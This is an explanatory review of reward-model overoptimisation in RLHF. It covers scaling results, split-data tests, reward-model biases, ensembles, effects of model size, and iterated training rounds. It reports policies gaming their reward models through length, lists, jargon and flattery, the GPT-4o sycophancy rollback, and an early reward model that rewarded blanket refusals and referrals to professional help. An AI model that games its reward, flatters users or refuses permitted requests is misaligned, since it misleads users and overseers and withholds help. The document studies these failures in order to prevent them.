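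The experiments on how the peak gold score depends on M, the number of comparisons, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies, and from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were exact, and about 95 to 96% when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fitted about equally well, so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. If the formula holds, doubling the data from 100,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 3%. Each doubling therefore lets a developer train only slightly further before the ranking fails.

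Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy, and used labels from a model instead of people. The formula also leaves out constants that a developer would need to calculate a safe stopping point for a real run. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that retraining the reward model between rounds reduces overoptimisation but doesn't eliminate it.

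### Anthropic's split-data test

Bai and colleagues looked for overoptimisation in a chatbot trained on real human preferences. They split their comparison data randomly in half and trained a "train" reward model on one half and a "test" reward model on the other. They trained policies against the train model only, and scored the policies with both models throughout the run. This follows the usual check for overfitting, in which a model that has memorised its training examples does worse on new ones.

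They repeated this with reward models and policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In every case, the train and test models gave similar average scores early in the run, but later the test model's were lower. In the run they describe in most detail, the two agreed until about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust.

The later gap shows that part of the gain in score was specific to one reward model. The two models had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of data, so a real improvement should have raised both scores about equally. But a gap in scores doesn't by itself mean the checkpoints were ranked in the wrong order. If the train model scores a late checkpoint 1.0 higher than an early one and the test model scores it 0.6 higher, both still rank the late one first.

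The early agreement is harder to interpret. It shows that the policy had not yet exploited errors found only in the train model, but the two models could have shared other errors, since both learned from the same crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, add that both reward models started from language models pretrained on the same text, which makes their errors more alike, so the test may have understated the problem. Bai's team also limited responses to 32 tokens, or about 25 words, which left the policies little room to raise their scores through length or elaborate formatting.

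### The snapshot study

A more direct test is the crowdworker comparison of checkpoints mentioned earlier, in which the reward model overestimated the progress of Anthropic's final chatbot. Crowdworkers held conversations in which two snapshots of the policy each offered a reply at every step, and chose the better one. To explain the overestimate, the team computed the snapshots' Elo scores in four ways:

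| Measurement | Conversations | Judge | Basis of the Elo score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts, where the snapshot wrote only the last reply | Reward model | Mean score |
| Mean score on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' conversations with the snapshots | Reward model | Mean score |
| Reward-model choices | The same crowdworker conversations | Reward model | Wins and losses |
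| Crowdworker choices | The same crowdworker conversations | Crowdworkers | Wins and losses |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the difference between two adjacent rows is the part of the overestimate due to that change. As an invented example, suppose the four methods measured gains of 300, 220, 215 and 150 Elo points for a late snapshot. The total overestimate would be 150 points, with 80 due to the change of conversations, 5 to using mean scores instead of choices, and 65 to disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same replies.

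In the real study too, the choice of conversations mattered far more than the choice between mean scores and wins. The held-out prompts resembled those the policy had trained on, while crowdworkers wrote different messages and reacted to what the snapshots said. In the crowdworker conversations, the weaker snapshot also continued from the stronger one's better replies, which may have made the two harder to tell apart.

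Scoring conversations like those in real use would largely have avoided this part of the overestimate. It doesn't come from the reward model's errors, so a held-out reward model would have made the same mistake on the same prompts. Exploited errors would show up in the remaining disagreement about identical replies, though some of that disagreement could be ordinary miscalibration.

Another cause, the team suggests, is that score gaps add up over a long run but people's preferences may not. The scores would then exaggerate progress over the whole run without putting any two checkpoints in the wrong order.

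### Biases that training amplifies

Policies exploit some well-known errors in reward models, which tend to favour long answers, lists, technical vocabulary and agreement with the user. These preferences were often reasonable in the training data, where a list might have made a complicated answer clearer, but training a policy on the reward model can turn a mild preference into a uniform habit. If the reward model gives bulleted lists the 0.3-point bonus imagined earlier, and training raises the share of responses with lists from 20% to 90%, the average score rises by 0.21 points, or 36 Elo points, even if none of the new lists helps anyone.

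In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured several of these preferences separately. They had a language model rewrite responses to increase one feature, such as length or flattery, while changing as little else as possible. For each of five features, three people judged each of 100 pairs of original and altered responses. They then compared the majority's choice with those of four reward models and three LLM judges. Overall, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases.

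The reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, but on only about 15% of those that tested lists, because people usually liked the lists too. A developer who tested the reward model only on ordinary pairs would find nothing wrong with its preference for lists, which becomes a problem when a policy starts using them everywhere.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested finished reward models, so their figures don't show how far a policy would exploit each preference. Eisenstein and colleagues examined trained policies and found that their assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Their summarization models wrote summaries that were too wordy when trained for overall quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

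Retraining helps only partly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which the response with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse, and the rate of conflict fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### Safeguards and their limits

A held-out reward model, which the developer uses only for evaluation, will not give a policy higher scores for exploiting errors that only the training reward model makes. Its usefulness depends on how much its errors differ from the training reward model's. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times on the same comparisons. At a given size, all 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But when one picked the best of several responses, the reward models that shared its pretraining rated the pick higher than those that didn't. Two reward models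 with different pretraining chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

A good held-out reward model should therefore start from a different pretrained model and learn from different comparisons. Preferably, those comparisons should come from different raters and include responses from late checkpoints. The held-out model will still share any mistaken preference that both groups of raters have. Llama 2's second reward model was this kind of check, but the overlap in training data weakened it.

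An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by averaging their scores or by subtracting a penalty when they disagree. Eisenstein and colleagues found ensembles more robust than single reward models, especially when the members had different pretraining. Fu and colleagues tested a variant that needs less compute because it averages the parameters of several reward models into one. The policy trained on it beat the starting model on 63% of prompts, whereas ordinary PPO had collapsed. To rank checkpoints with an ensemble, the developer should combine the members' score differences on each prompt, because each member's raw scores include arbitrary constants that make their median or minimum across members meaningless.

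Disagreement within the ensemble is also a useful warning. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. GPT-4 agreed with the human label 96% of the time on the 500 test pairs where the models' average preference for that label was strongest, but only 54% where the average was close to zero. If a checkpoint's lead comes mainly from prompts where the members disagree, a person should look at those responses. Agreement is less informative. In one of Eisenstein and colleagues' examples, every member of an ensemble gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the user.

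An LLM judge from another model family is further removed from the training data because it never saw the developer's comparisons. Fu and colleagues used such a judge to detect the collapse of their PPO run. But the judge has its own biases, some of which are similar to the reward model's. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, LLM judges chose the more flattering response about 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. If training has made a checkpoint more flattering, the judge may confirm the reward model's mistake. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes such judges as compressing another model's approximation of human values.

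Comparing checkpoints at equal KL divergence is a sensible way to avoid favouring one because it trained longer, provided both runs used the same method and starting model. It can't show whether both checkpoints are already past the peak in quality, and it is unreliable across different methods. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of only 5.9, while Bai and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs could approach 100. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same overoptimisation. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting quality, while a targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour and add little divergence.

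Length control removes one known bias from a comparison, but it hasn't reliably prevented overoptimisation when developers built it into training. In the 2024 study of direct alignment methods, a length penalty didn't fix the decline in win rate and may have worsened it. Fu and colleagues used a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and trained the policy on only the quality output. The resulting responses were about four times as long as the starting model's, and none won a comparison judged by DeepSeek-V3.

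## Is the substitution safer for small and medium models?

A developer who can't afford many human ratings might let the reward model choose between checkpoints of the smaller models and save the raters for the flagship. This assumes that the reward model ranks the smaller models' checkpoints more reliably than the flagship's. Several arguments support the assumption, but most depend on the reward model, its data or the stakes, not on the size of the policy.

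### Arguments for relying on it more

The reward model can be larger than the policy it grades. A company that has trained a large reward model for its flagship can also use it to grade a chatbot a tenth of the size, but may have no larger model with which to grade the flagship. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports a direct test that trained one 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model gave the best style-corrected results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests. The policy tended to raise its score by writing longer answers when trained with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, but response length stayed much more stable with the largest one.

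*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) also found gains when the reward model was larger than the policy. Raychev et al. trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write stories, using generative reward models of up to 14 billion parameters, and rated the results with a separate 32-billion-parameter evaluator. Among reward models that gave only a verdict, the largest produced the best policy. Among those that reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter model produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

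A larger reward model doesn't help on every task, however. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, compared reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters. Policies trained with the larger one were better at mathematics and coding, but those trained with the smaller one did clearly better on AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers. They suspect that the larger model had overfitted the noise in people's preferences.

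Another argument is that weaker models make plainer mistakes. *Judging the Judges* (2024) reports that LLM judges detect completely wrong answers better than partly wrong ones, and reward models may have the same difficulty. Bai and colleagues found a related pattern in their own reward models. When they kept only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, pair accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. They give three explanations:

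- Telling good responses apart may require more ability.
- The training data contains few very good responses.
- Two responses that both score high usually have similar scores, so the pair is a close one.

The difficulty of judging good responses is the only factor that clearly favours small policies. The reward model can also lack training examples from small models if raters rarely saw their responses. Close pairs are common whenever two checkpoints are nearly equal in quality, whatever their size. A small policy can also reach the high-scoring range as training raises its score.

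Quality gaps between checkpoints may be wider for small models because they often gain more from RLHF. Using a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, Hou and colleagues found that the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 to 200 billion parameters. If each gain were spread evenly over ten checkpoints, adjacent checkpoints would differ by 0.44 points for the smaller policy and 0.19 for the larger. Assuming equal noise, telling adjacent checkpoints apart would take more than five times as many prompts for the larger policy.

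In the same study, performance on most reasoning tasks rose quickly and then flattened, while the reward kept increasing. Two late checkpoints of a small model can therefore be almost equal in quality, even if the whole run improved it greatly.

Choosing the wrong checkpoint usually does less harm when the model is small, because the developer can repeat the run cheaply and fewer people may depend on the result. This is a good reason to accept a less reliable ranking, but it doesn't make the ranking more reliable. The harm is greater if the small model serves many users or if its result determines how the company trains its flagship model.

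### What Anthropic's scan of sizes found

Much of the evidence on model size comes from the train/test experiments by Bai and colleagues. They trained seven policies, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model. They then trained seven more, each against a reward model of its own size. Held-out reward models of all seven sizes scored every policy, giving 49 evaluations for each set of policies.

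The larger held-out reward models spread the policies' scores further apart. The team took this as evidence that larger reward models are better at distinguishing policy performance, which agreed with its calibration studies.

The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter model. A developer who used a small reward model both to train and to rank a small policy could have missed this decline. Ranking with the largest available reward model would be a sensible precaution and would take little compute, since that model only has to score the responses.

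Small policies were also less stable during training, even against the large reward model, and the team had to cut some runs short. Instability can make it more important to choose the right checkpoint, because if a run deteriorates suddenly, its best checkpoint may come well before the end.

This scan doesn't show how well a reward model ranks candidates of similar quality. The largest policy had 4,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, so even a poor evaluator might have ranked the policies in roughly the right order. Human raters also did not judge these runs.

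For pair accuracy, Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 ln(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 ln(D/80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model, and D is the number of comparisons it learned from. With 80,000 comparisons, the formula gives about 66% for the smallest reward model and 72% for the largest. Quadrupling the parameters or doubling the comparisons adds about one percentage point.

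If a reward model's errors fall equally on both checkpoints, the smallest reward model would need nearly twice as many prompts as the largest to detect the same lead, and a developer can easily supply the extra prompts. The stronger reason to use a large reward model is that it may make fewer systematic errors.

Size has a less regular effect on some data. When the team trained reward models on the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues, accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million parameters and a few billion. The team noted that a 6-billion-parameter model wrote the summaries, which may be related. If so, a reward model much smaller than the model it grades could have particular difficulty, but the team didn't test this.

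### Unfamiliar responses and close siblings

Nearly all of Anthropic's comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models. Bai and colleagues warned that responses from much smaller models tend to fall outside the reward models' training data, which they thought was the likely cause of the small policies' instability. For example, a small chatbot might contradict itself halfway through an answer. A person would easily notice this, but a reward model trained on the larger models' responses has seen few such errors and has learned mostly about differences in detail and tone.

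Despite this problem, crowdworkers judged that policies more than fifty times smaller than the 52-billion-parameter model improved with training, which surprised the team. The reward model therefore gave useful scores to many unfamiliar responses. This is encouraging for comparing a trained small policy with its starting model, but choosing between two similar checkpoints requires finer distinctions.

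Sibling checkpoints of a small model can be as close in quality as those of a large one. Two checkpoints saved 50 steps apart may give equally good answers to most prompts, and a reward model will still give those answers different scores. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this oversensitivity and distinguishes it from the ability to tell good responses from bad ones, since a reward model can do that well and still be oversensitive.

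Oversensitivity distorts a ranking when the unwarranted score differences consistently favour one checkpoint, such as one that has started to open every answer with a compliment. This can happen even when the policy is small or the reward model is large.

### Do small policies exploit the reward model less?

Gao and colleagues found that a policy of 1.2 billion parameters exploited a reward model's errors about as much as one of 6 billion did. They trained both against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The larger policy started at a higher quality and gained less, but both reached their best gold score at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

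The larger policy also moved less from its starting point in the same number of steps. The smaller policy would therefore have peaked in fewer steps, so its size did not protect it. However, the study tested only two policy sizes.

Reward-model size had a clearer effect. Gao and colleagues varied it from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy and the amount of data fixed. In their reinforcement learning formula, α stayed constant and β fell as the reward model grew. In the earlier example, with α at 0.5, lowering β only from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to about 106.

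Even very small policies overoptimise. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* used a policy of 410 million parameters and reward models of 70 and 160 million, and some overoptimisation remained after four rounds of retraining.

Raychev and colleagues found a different relationship with policy size when the reward model reasoned before choosing. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model of this kind, policies of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters peaked near the end of the recorded training, at about step 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. The larger policies may have exploited the reward model sooner, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

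Another reward model of the same size gave only a verdict, and the 8-billion-parameter policy trained with it did not peak early. That policy reached its highest rating at step 450 and was the best in the comparison, even though its reward model was half its size. Hou and colleagues also improved a 200-billion-parameter policy with a 32-billion-parameter reward model. A reward model can therefore help train a policy larger than itself, but how long it stays reliable depends on more than the two sizes.

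These studies tested reward models as training signals, and none had experts rank neighbouring checkpoints. Raychev and colleagues used an evaluator trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories, and it could rate a checkpoint highly despite an obvious fault. At the best checkpoint of one 4-billion-parameter policy, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line. A judge that compares two responses to one prompt can't detect this repetition, but a person who reads twenty stories would notice it.

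### Applying a small model's result to a large one

Developers can use a small model to choose a setting for a larger one. For example, a team might train a small chatbot on three mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, rank the results with the reward model, and use the winning mixture for the larger model. This assumes that the reward model ranked the small checkpoints correctly and that the same order holds at the larger size. Human ratings of the small checkpoints can test the first assumption but not the second.

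Bai and colleagues found that when policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model, plots of their scores against the square root of the KL divergence were roughly parallel lines. They conjectured that, if this pattern holds, a developer could estimate a large policy's final score from its starting score and a small policy's gain. But Gao and colleagues and Hou and colleagues measured smaller gains for larger policies, which suggests that such an estimate could be too high.

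The direction of an effect can also change with model size. In Anthropic's experiments, RLHF lowered the smaller models' performance on a range of standard language tests, but improved the results of the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models when they received no worked examples. A team that studied only small models would have concluded that RLHF reduces general ability. Bai and colleagues warn that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about larger ones.

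In their experiments on data mixtures, increasing the weight of harmlessness comparisons from 1 to 10 in reward-model training raised the error rate on helpfulness by 7.4% for the 13-million-parameter reward model but by only 1.5% for the largest. A search for the best mixture using small reward models would therefore exaggerate the importance of this weight. The mixture it selected would probably do little harm to a large reward model, but that doesn't show it is the best mixture for training a large policy.

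A stopping point is riskier to transfer from one model size to another. In the experiments with the reasoning reward model, the 1.7-billion-parameter policy kept improving until about step 460. A developer who trained the 8-billion-parameter policy for that long would have gone 330 steps past its peak.

To check whether a choice transfers to a larger model, the developer can train that model with the two best settings from the small one and have experts compare the results. Including a setting that did poorly on the small model would help reveal whether the ranking reverses. If two large runs cost too much, a medium model can provide a partial check. Suppose mixture A leads B by 0.30 points on the small model and 0.12 on the medium one, each with a standard error of 0.08. The lead has apparently shrunk by 0.18, but the standard error of that change is 0.11, so the developer can't yet tell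 whether A's advantage shrinks as models get larger.

The check needs some human judgement because the reward model can repeat the same mistake, such as overrating bulleted lists, at every size.

### Conditions that matter more than size

There is no established parameter count below which a reward model can safely replace human raters. Bai and colleagues mention that RLHF reduced general ability in models below roughly 10 billion parameters, but that figure describes benchmark performance in one family of models from 2022, not the reliability of checkpoint rankings.

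It matters more whether the reward model has learned from responses like those it will grade. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on benchmark pairs may be misleading when the policy's own responses differ substantially from them. In the training experiments in *RewardBench 2*, policies did much worse when the reward model had learned from a different distribution of prompts or started from a different base model than the policy. A developer who wants to rank small checkpoints should therefore include small models' responses in the comparison data and measure pair accuracy on those responses separately.

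The amount of comparison data can also matter more than model size. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The experiments also provided weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, whether they achieved that loss through more parameters or more data.

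A reward model that does better on held-out pairs isn't necessarily better once the policy starts to change. Raychev and colleagues found that reward models that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on human-written stories at every size, but models that gave only a verdict trained the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings.

Whether the substitution is safe also depends on how close the candidates are in quality, how hard the developer has optimised them against the reward model, and what the choice will affect. A reward model may be good enough to reject a small checkpoint that has plainly collapsed, but not to choose between two late checkpoints from the same run. A small experiment that sets the flagship model's data mixture deserves more expert attention than its training cost would suggest.

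## Why do the early rounds still need expert evaluation?

The first round's reward model is the least tested and has learned from the fewest comparisons, so a later reward model would probably score the same responses more accurately. Within a single run, though, the reward model agrees best with human raters at the first steps, before the policy has learned to exploit the reward model's errors. A developer who confuses early steps with early rounds might trust the scores most at the start of a project and leave expert evaluation until the end.

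### A first reward model with little data

In the first round, the reward model has few comparisons to learn from. Meta's first batch for Llama 2, for example, had 5,561 pairs. The small number may matter less than expected. The accuracy formula that Bai and colleagues fitted to their data implies that cutting the comparisons from 80,000 to 5,561 lowers accuracy by about four percentage points, as long as the test pairs resemble the training pairs.

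In the first round, the reward model often has to rank responses that don't resemble its training pairs, which come from a weaker chatbot. The 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in Anthropic's first dataset all came from a model that had not yet had RLHF training. That model performed much like an ordinary language model with a few sample conversations in its prompt. Comparing responses from such a model presumably teaches a reward model more about avoiding plain mistakes than about what makes a good answer excellent.

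Bai and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether the source of the comparisons matters. They trained one reward model on the first dataset alone and another on the same number of comparisons, drawn equally from the first chatbot, from rejection sampling and from policies trained with reinforcement learning. They then trained a 52-billion-parameter policy against each reward model, with identical settings. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model had learned from the mixture. Because the datasets were equal in size, the gain came from the kind of responses in them, and a developer in the first round has only responses from the first chatbot.

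The policy also moves away from this data as soon as training begins. Suppose that 20 of the 10,000 responses in the first 5,000 comparisons contain a table, and the trained policy puts a table in 30% of its responses. The reward model's scores for those responses then depend heavily on 20 examples.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those the current policy would be more likely to produce. This method needs no new labels and improved the final policies in the paper's summarisation and chatbot experiments. In the example, however, it would only make the 20 examples count for more. An expert who read 50 of the policy's new responses would find about 15 with tables and could judge whether the tables helped.

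In the first round, the developer also has no record of how well the reward model predicts human raters' choices. If, over four earlier rounds, the reward model had predicted win rates of 57 to 60% for each round's new version and human raters had given it 52 or 53%, the developer would know to discount the next prediction. Without that record, a predicted 57% might reflect a large improvement, a small one or a decline.

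Meta relied on people at this stage when it developed AI characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions, the first seven from before the public launch in July 2024. Human raters compared these early versions side by side with their predecessors. After the launch, the team could also run week-long tests that gave random groups of users different versions, and seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement. Such tests give developers an outside check that they lack in the first rounds, although engagement is a different goal from accuracy or good advice.

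### Instructions and labels that are still unsettled

Developers often don't know what to ask raters until they see what the chatbot does. Nie and colleagues changed their questions in response to user feedback, new features such as image generation, and observed failures. They always asked whether a reply was an unnecessary refusal and whether it repeated a stock pattern.

Each change to the rating instructions can make older labels misleading. Suppose raters label 5,000 pairs under an instruction to reward thoroughness, then another 5,000 under an instruction to prefer brevity. A reward model trained on all 10,000 learns a compromise that matches neither instruction, and ranks checkpoints by it. Experts who know the new instruction can apply it the day it takes effect.

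Raters may also misunderstand what the developer wants. In an early version of Anthropic's data collection, crowdworkers had to provoke harmful behaviour while choosing the less harmful of two replies. This confused some of them and often led to errors in the data.

A reward model copies such errors, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons can't reveal them, because the same raters labelled those too. For example, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with broken web links. Suppose that in 10% of pairs, one response contains such a link, and raters choose that response 70% of the time. On these pairs, a reward model that always prefers the response with the link matches the raters 70% of the time, while one that always rejects it matches them 30% of the time. If the two models are equally accurate on all other pairs, the first is four percentage points more accurate overall,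 so a developer who selected reward models by test accuracy would choose the one that had learned the raters' mistake.

Someone has to click on the links to find the problem. The same error can survive into the fifth round, but by then more people have used the chatbot and had a chance to notice it.

### Choices that shape later rounds

An early labelling decision at Anthropic affected its policies long afterwards. For its harmlessness data, the team asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. This let crowdworkers explore how badly the chatbot could behave, but after the first turn, the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind.

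The reward model therefore learned what to avoid without learning what to do instead. A flat refusal was enough to earn a high harmlessness score, which helps explain why so many policies urged users to seek professional help. Bai and colleagues partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommended that other developers have raters choose the better reply. The pattern was not visible in the high harmlessness scores, but a researcher who read a few dozen replies would have seen it.

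Choosing the wrong checkpoint can have a similar effect. Suppose the first reward model overrates cautious answers and selects a checkpoint that hedges on almost every prompt. In the next round, raters mostly compare one hedged answer with another, so their choices provide little evidence about whether a direct answer would have been better. The retrained reward model may then still overrate caution. Bai and colleagues worried that reinforcement learning would make responses less varied, and partly addressed this by collecting comparisons from several snapshots and rounds at once.

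Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this feedback mathematically. They treat iterative RLHF as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds by retraining on the policy's output. A policy that took this retraining into account would maximise

effective reward = r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

where r is the current score of response y to prompt x. I describes how the reward model's parameters would shift if that response counted slightly more in its training data, and g is the direction of change that most raises the policy's average score. The added term is negative if retraining on the response would lower the policy's scores. An overrated response then becomes less attractive, because retraining can correct the overestimate.

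Standard algorithms such as PPO use only r. Gauthier and colleagues show that this can lead to what they call alignment collapse, where the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting data reinforces them. They propose a penalty that approximates the term that these algorithms omit, and report that it prevented collapse in small simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

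The derivation assumes that retraining always reaches a unique best reward model, but this isn't guaranteed for large neural networks. In experiments with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Retraining can therefore correct an early mistake, but a developer shouldn't assume that it will.

### A simulation of four rounds

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests how far retraining corrects early errors. The researchers used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for simulating human feedback, and replaced the human raters with a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. In each round, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model labelled one as better. The researchers trained a much smaller proxy reward model on these labels and ran PPO against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated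 the cycle four times, usually with eight random seeds, and tested the policy every 300 steps on 2,000 held-out instructions.

They varied three decisions that any developer of an iterative system has to make:

| Decision | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the new reward model? | Latest round only, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or everything so far | Using everything worked best |
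| Which reward model trains the policy? | Latest, average score of all, lowest score of all, or one model with averaged parameters | Little difference with 70-million-parameter reward models; combining scores helped more with 160 million |
| Where does the new policy start? | Original imitation-trained model, latest policy, or a point between the latest policy and its own starting point | The original model was the most reliable start |

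Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence exceeded about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point however the comparisons were chosen, as long as each policy started from the original model. The gap between the proxy and gold scores also narrowed. But most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

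Part of the improvement came from more data, since a reward model trained on every comparison so far had 1,000 in the first round and 4,000 in the fourth. But a model trained only on the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first-round model, so comparisons of recent responses helped even when their number stayed the same.

On the same scale, the full distributions of the proxy and gold scores moved apart again at high KL divergence in every round, and fastest in the first. Average scores alone can therefore miss part of the disagreement between the two.

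The results on which policy to start each round from are the most relevant to early evaluation. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round and didn't recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Prolonged training had also made its responses less varied, which left less for later rounds to improve. Starting from an intermediate point produced steady gains on average, but the runs that had overoptimised badly still didn't recover.

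An early mistake does less harm if the developer restarts from the original model every round, because the mistake then carries over only through the comparisons. But each restart discards the previous round's training. A developer who continues from the latest policy instead has more reason to have experts examine that policy first.

The study used a gold model instead of human raters, so it can't show how well the method works with people. The gold model applied the same standard in every round, whereas instructions for human raters change and raters misread them. Its scores were also treated as correct even when they were wrong, as in the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues. Most importantly, the researchers could check the gold score whenever they wanted. A developer sees only the proxy score, and would need human ratings to discover that a policy had stopped improving in the second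 round.

### Why the need for people does not end

Although early rounds carry special risks, later comparisons are harder to judge. Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the first chatbot, 70% on rejection-sampled pairs, and 67% on pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning.

Because one reward model produced all three figures, the decline reflects harder pairs, not damage from retraining. If the reward model's errors fall equally on both checkpoints, a true lead of 5 points over a 50% win rate appears as 2.4 points at 74% accuracy and 1.7 at 67%. Detecting the lead at 67% accuracy would take about twice as many prompts as at 74%. True leads also tend to shrink as gains level off.

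These accuracies are consistent with the simulation, because a reward model can track the policy's overall progress more closely after each retraining even as individual comparisons get harder. In the first rounds, people mainly have to establish that the reward model and the instructions favor the right behavior, and later they have to settle close choices between good candidates.

Even a crude reward model can reject an early checkpoint that writes nonsense, but it can misrank checkpoints that differ greatly if it is wrong about a whole type of response. For example, a reward model like Anthropic's early one would rank a checkpoint that refuses every sensitive request first on harmlessness by a wide margin. Experts are therefore needed even when the differences between checkpoints are large, not just for close choices.

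### What experts notice

Experts know things the raters didn't, so they can catch some problems the raters missed. A pharmacist will notice a wrong dose in a fluent paragraph, but a crowdworker with two minutes and no medical training will probably choose the answer that sounds more complete and confident. A reward model trained on the crowdworker's choices learns the same preference.

Other problems, such as Llama 2's loss of skill at rhyming, become visible only across many responses. Flattery can also go unnoticed in a single conversation, where a compliment may be appropriate. Someone who reads forty conversations will notice that the chatbot praises every business plan.

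In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT for almost a year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April and began to reverse the update three days later.

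Before the release, the update had done well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets. The small group of users who tried it also seemed to like it. But some of the internal experts who spent time talking to the model felt its behaviour was "slightly off". OpenAI had to decide whether to withhold the update because of these impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

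OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but had combined badly. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Developers often rank experimental settings one at a time in early rounds, so they could miss the same kind of interaction.

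The episode doesn't show that experts reliably identify such faults. The testers had not explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The testers' misgivings were clearly important in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that proved harmless.

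The case also concerns a late decision about whether to release a mature product, rather than a choice between early checkpoints by reward-model score. It is still relevant to early rounds because developers then usually have even fewer tests for specific faults and depend more on people noticing problems that nobody has identified yet. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when user tests look good.

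### Using expert feedback to update the reward model

Expert judgements can improve the reward model as well as check it. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied tasks where experts can judge quality but can't read every response. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan AI safety experiments. In both cases, the proxy reward model was a copy of the model being trained.

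In one method, the researchers improved the proxy's grading instructions:

1. The expert grades a sample of the policy's responses and explains each grade.
2. From these explanations, the researchers produce several candidate grading guides and keep those that make the proxy agree best with the expert.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new responses. If the average has fallen by at least one standard deviation, the cycle starts again with a new guide. Otherwise training continues.

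The fourth step uses the expert to evaluate checkpoints and stops the run when the expert's grades fall, even if the proxy's scores are still rising. In this method, Ye and Benton used most of their expert budget for these checks and for choosing between versions of the proxy. They checked often because they found overoptimisation difficult to reverse, as it was in the four-round simulation.

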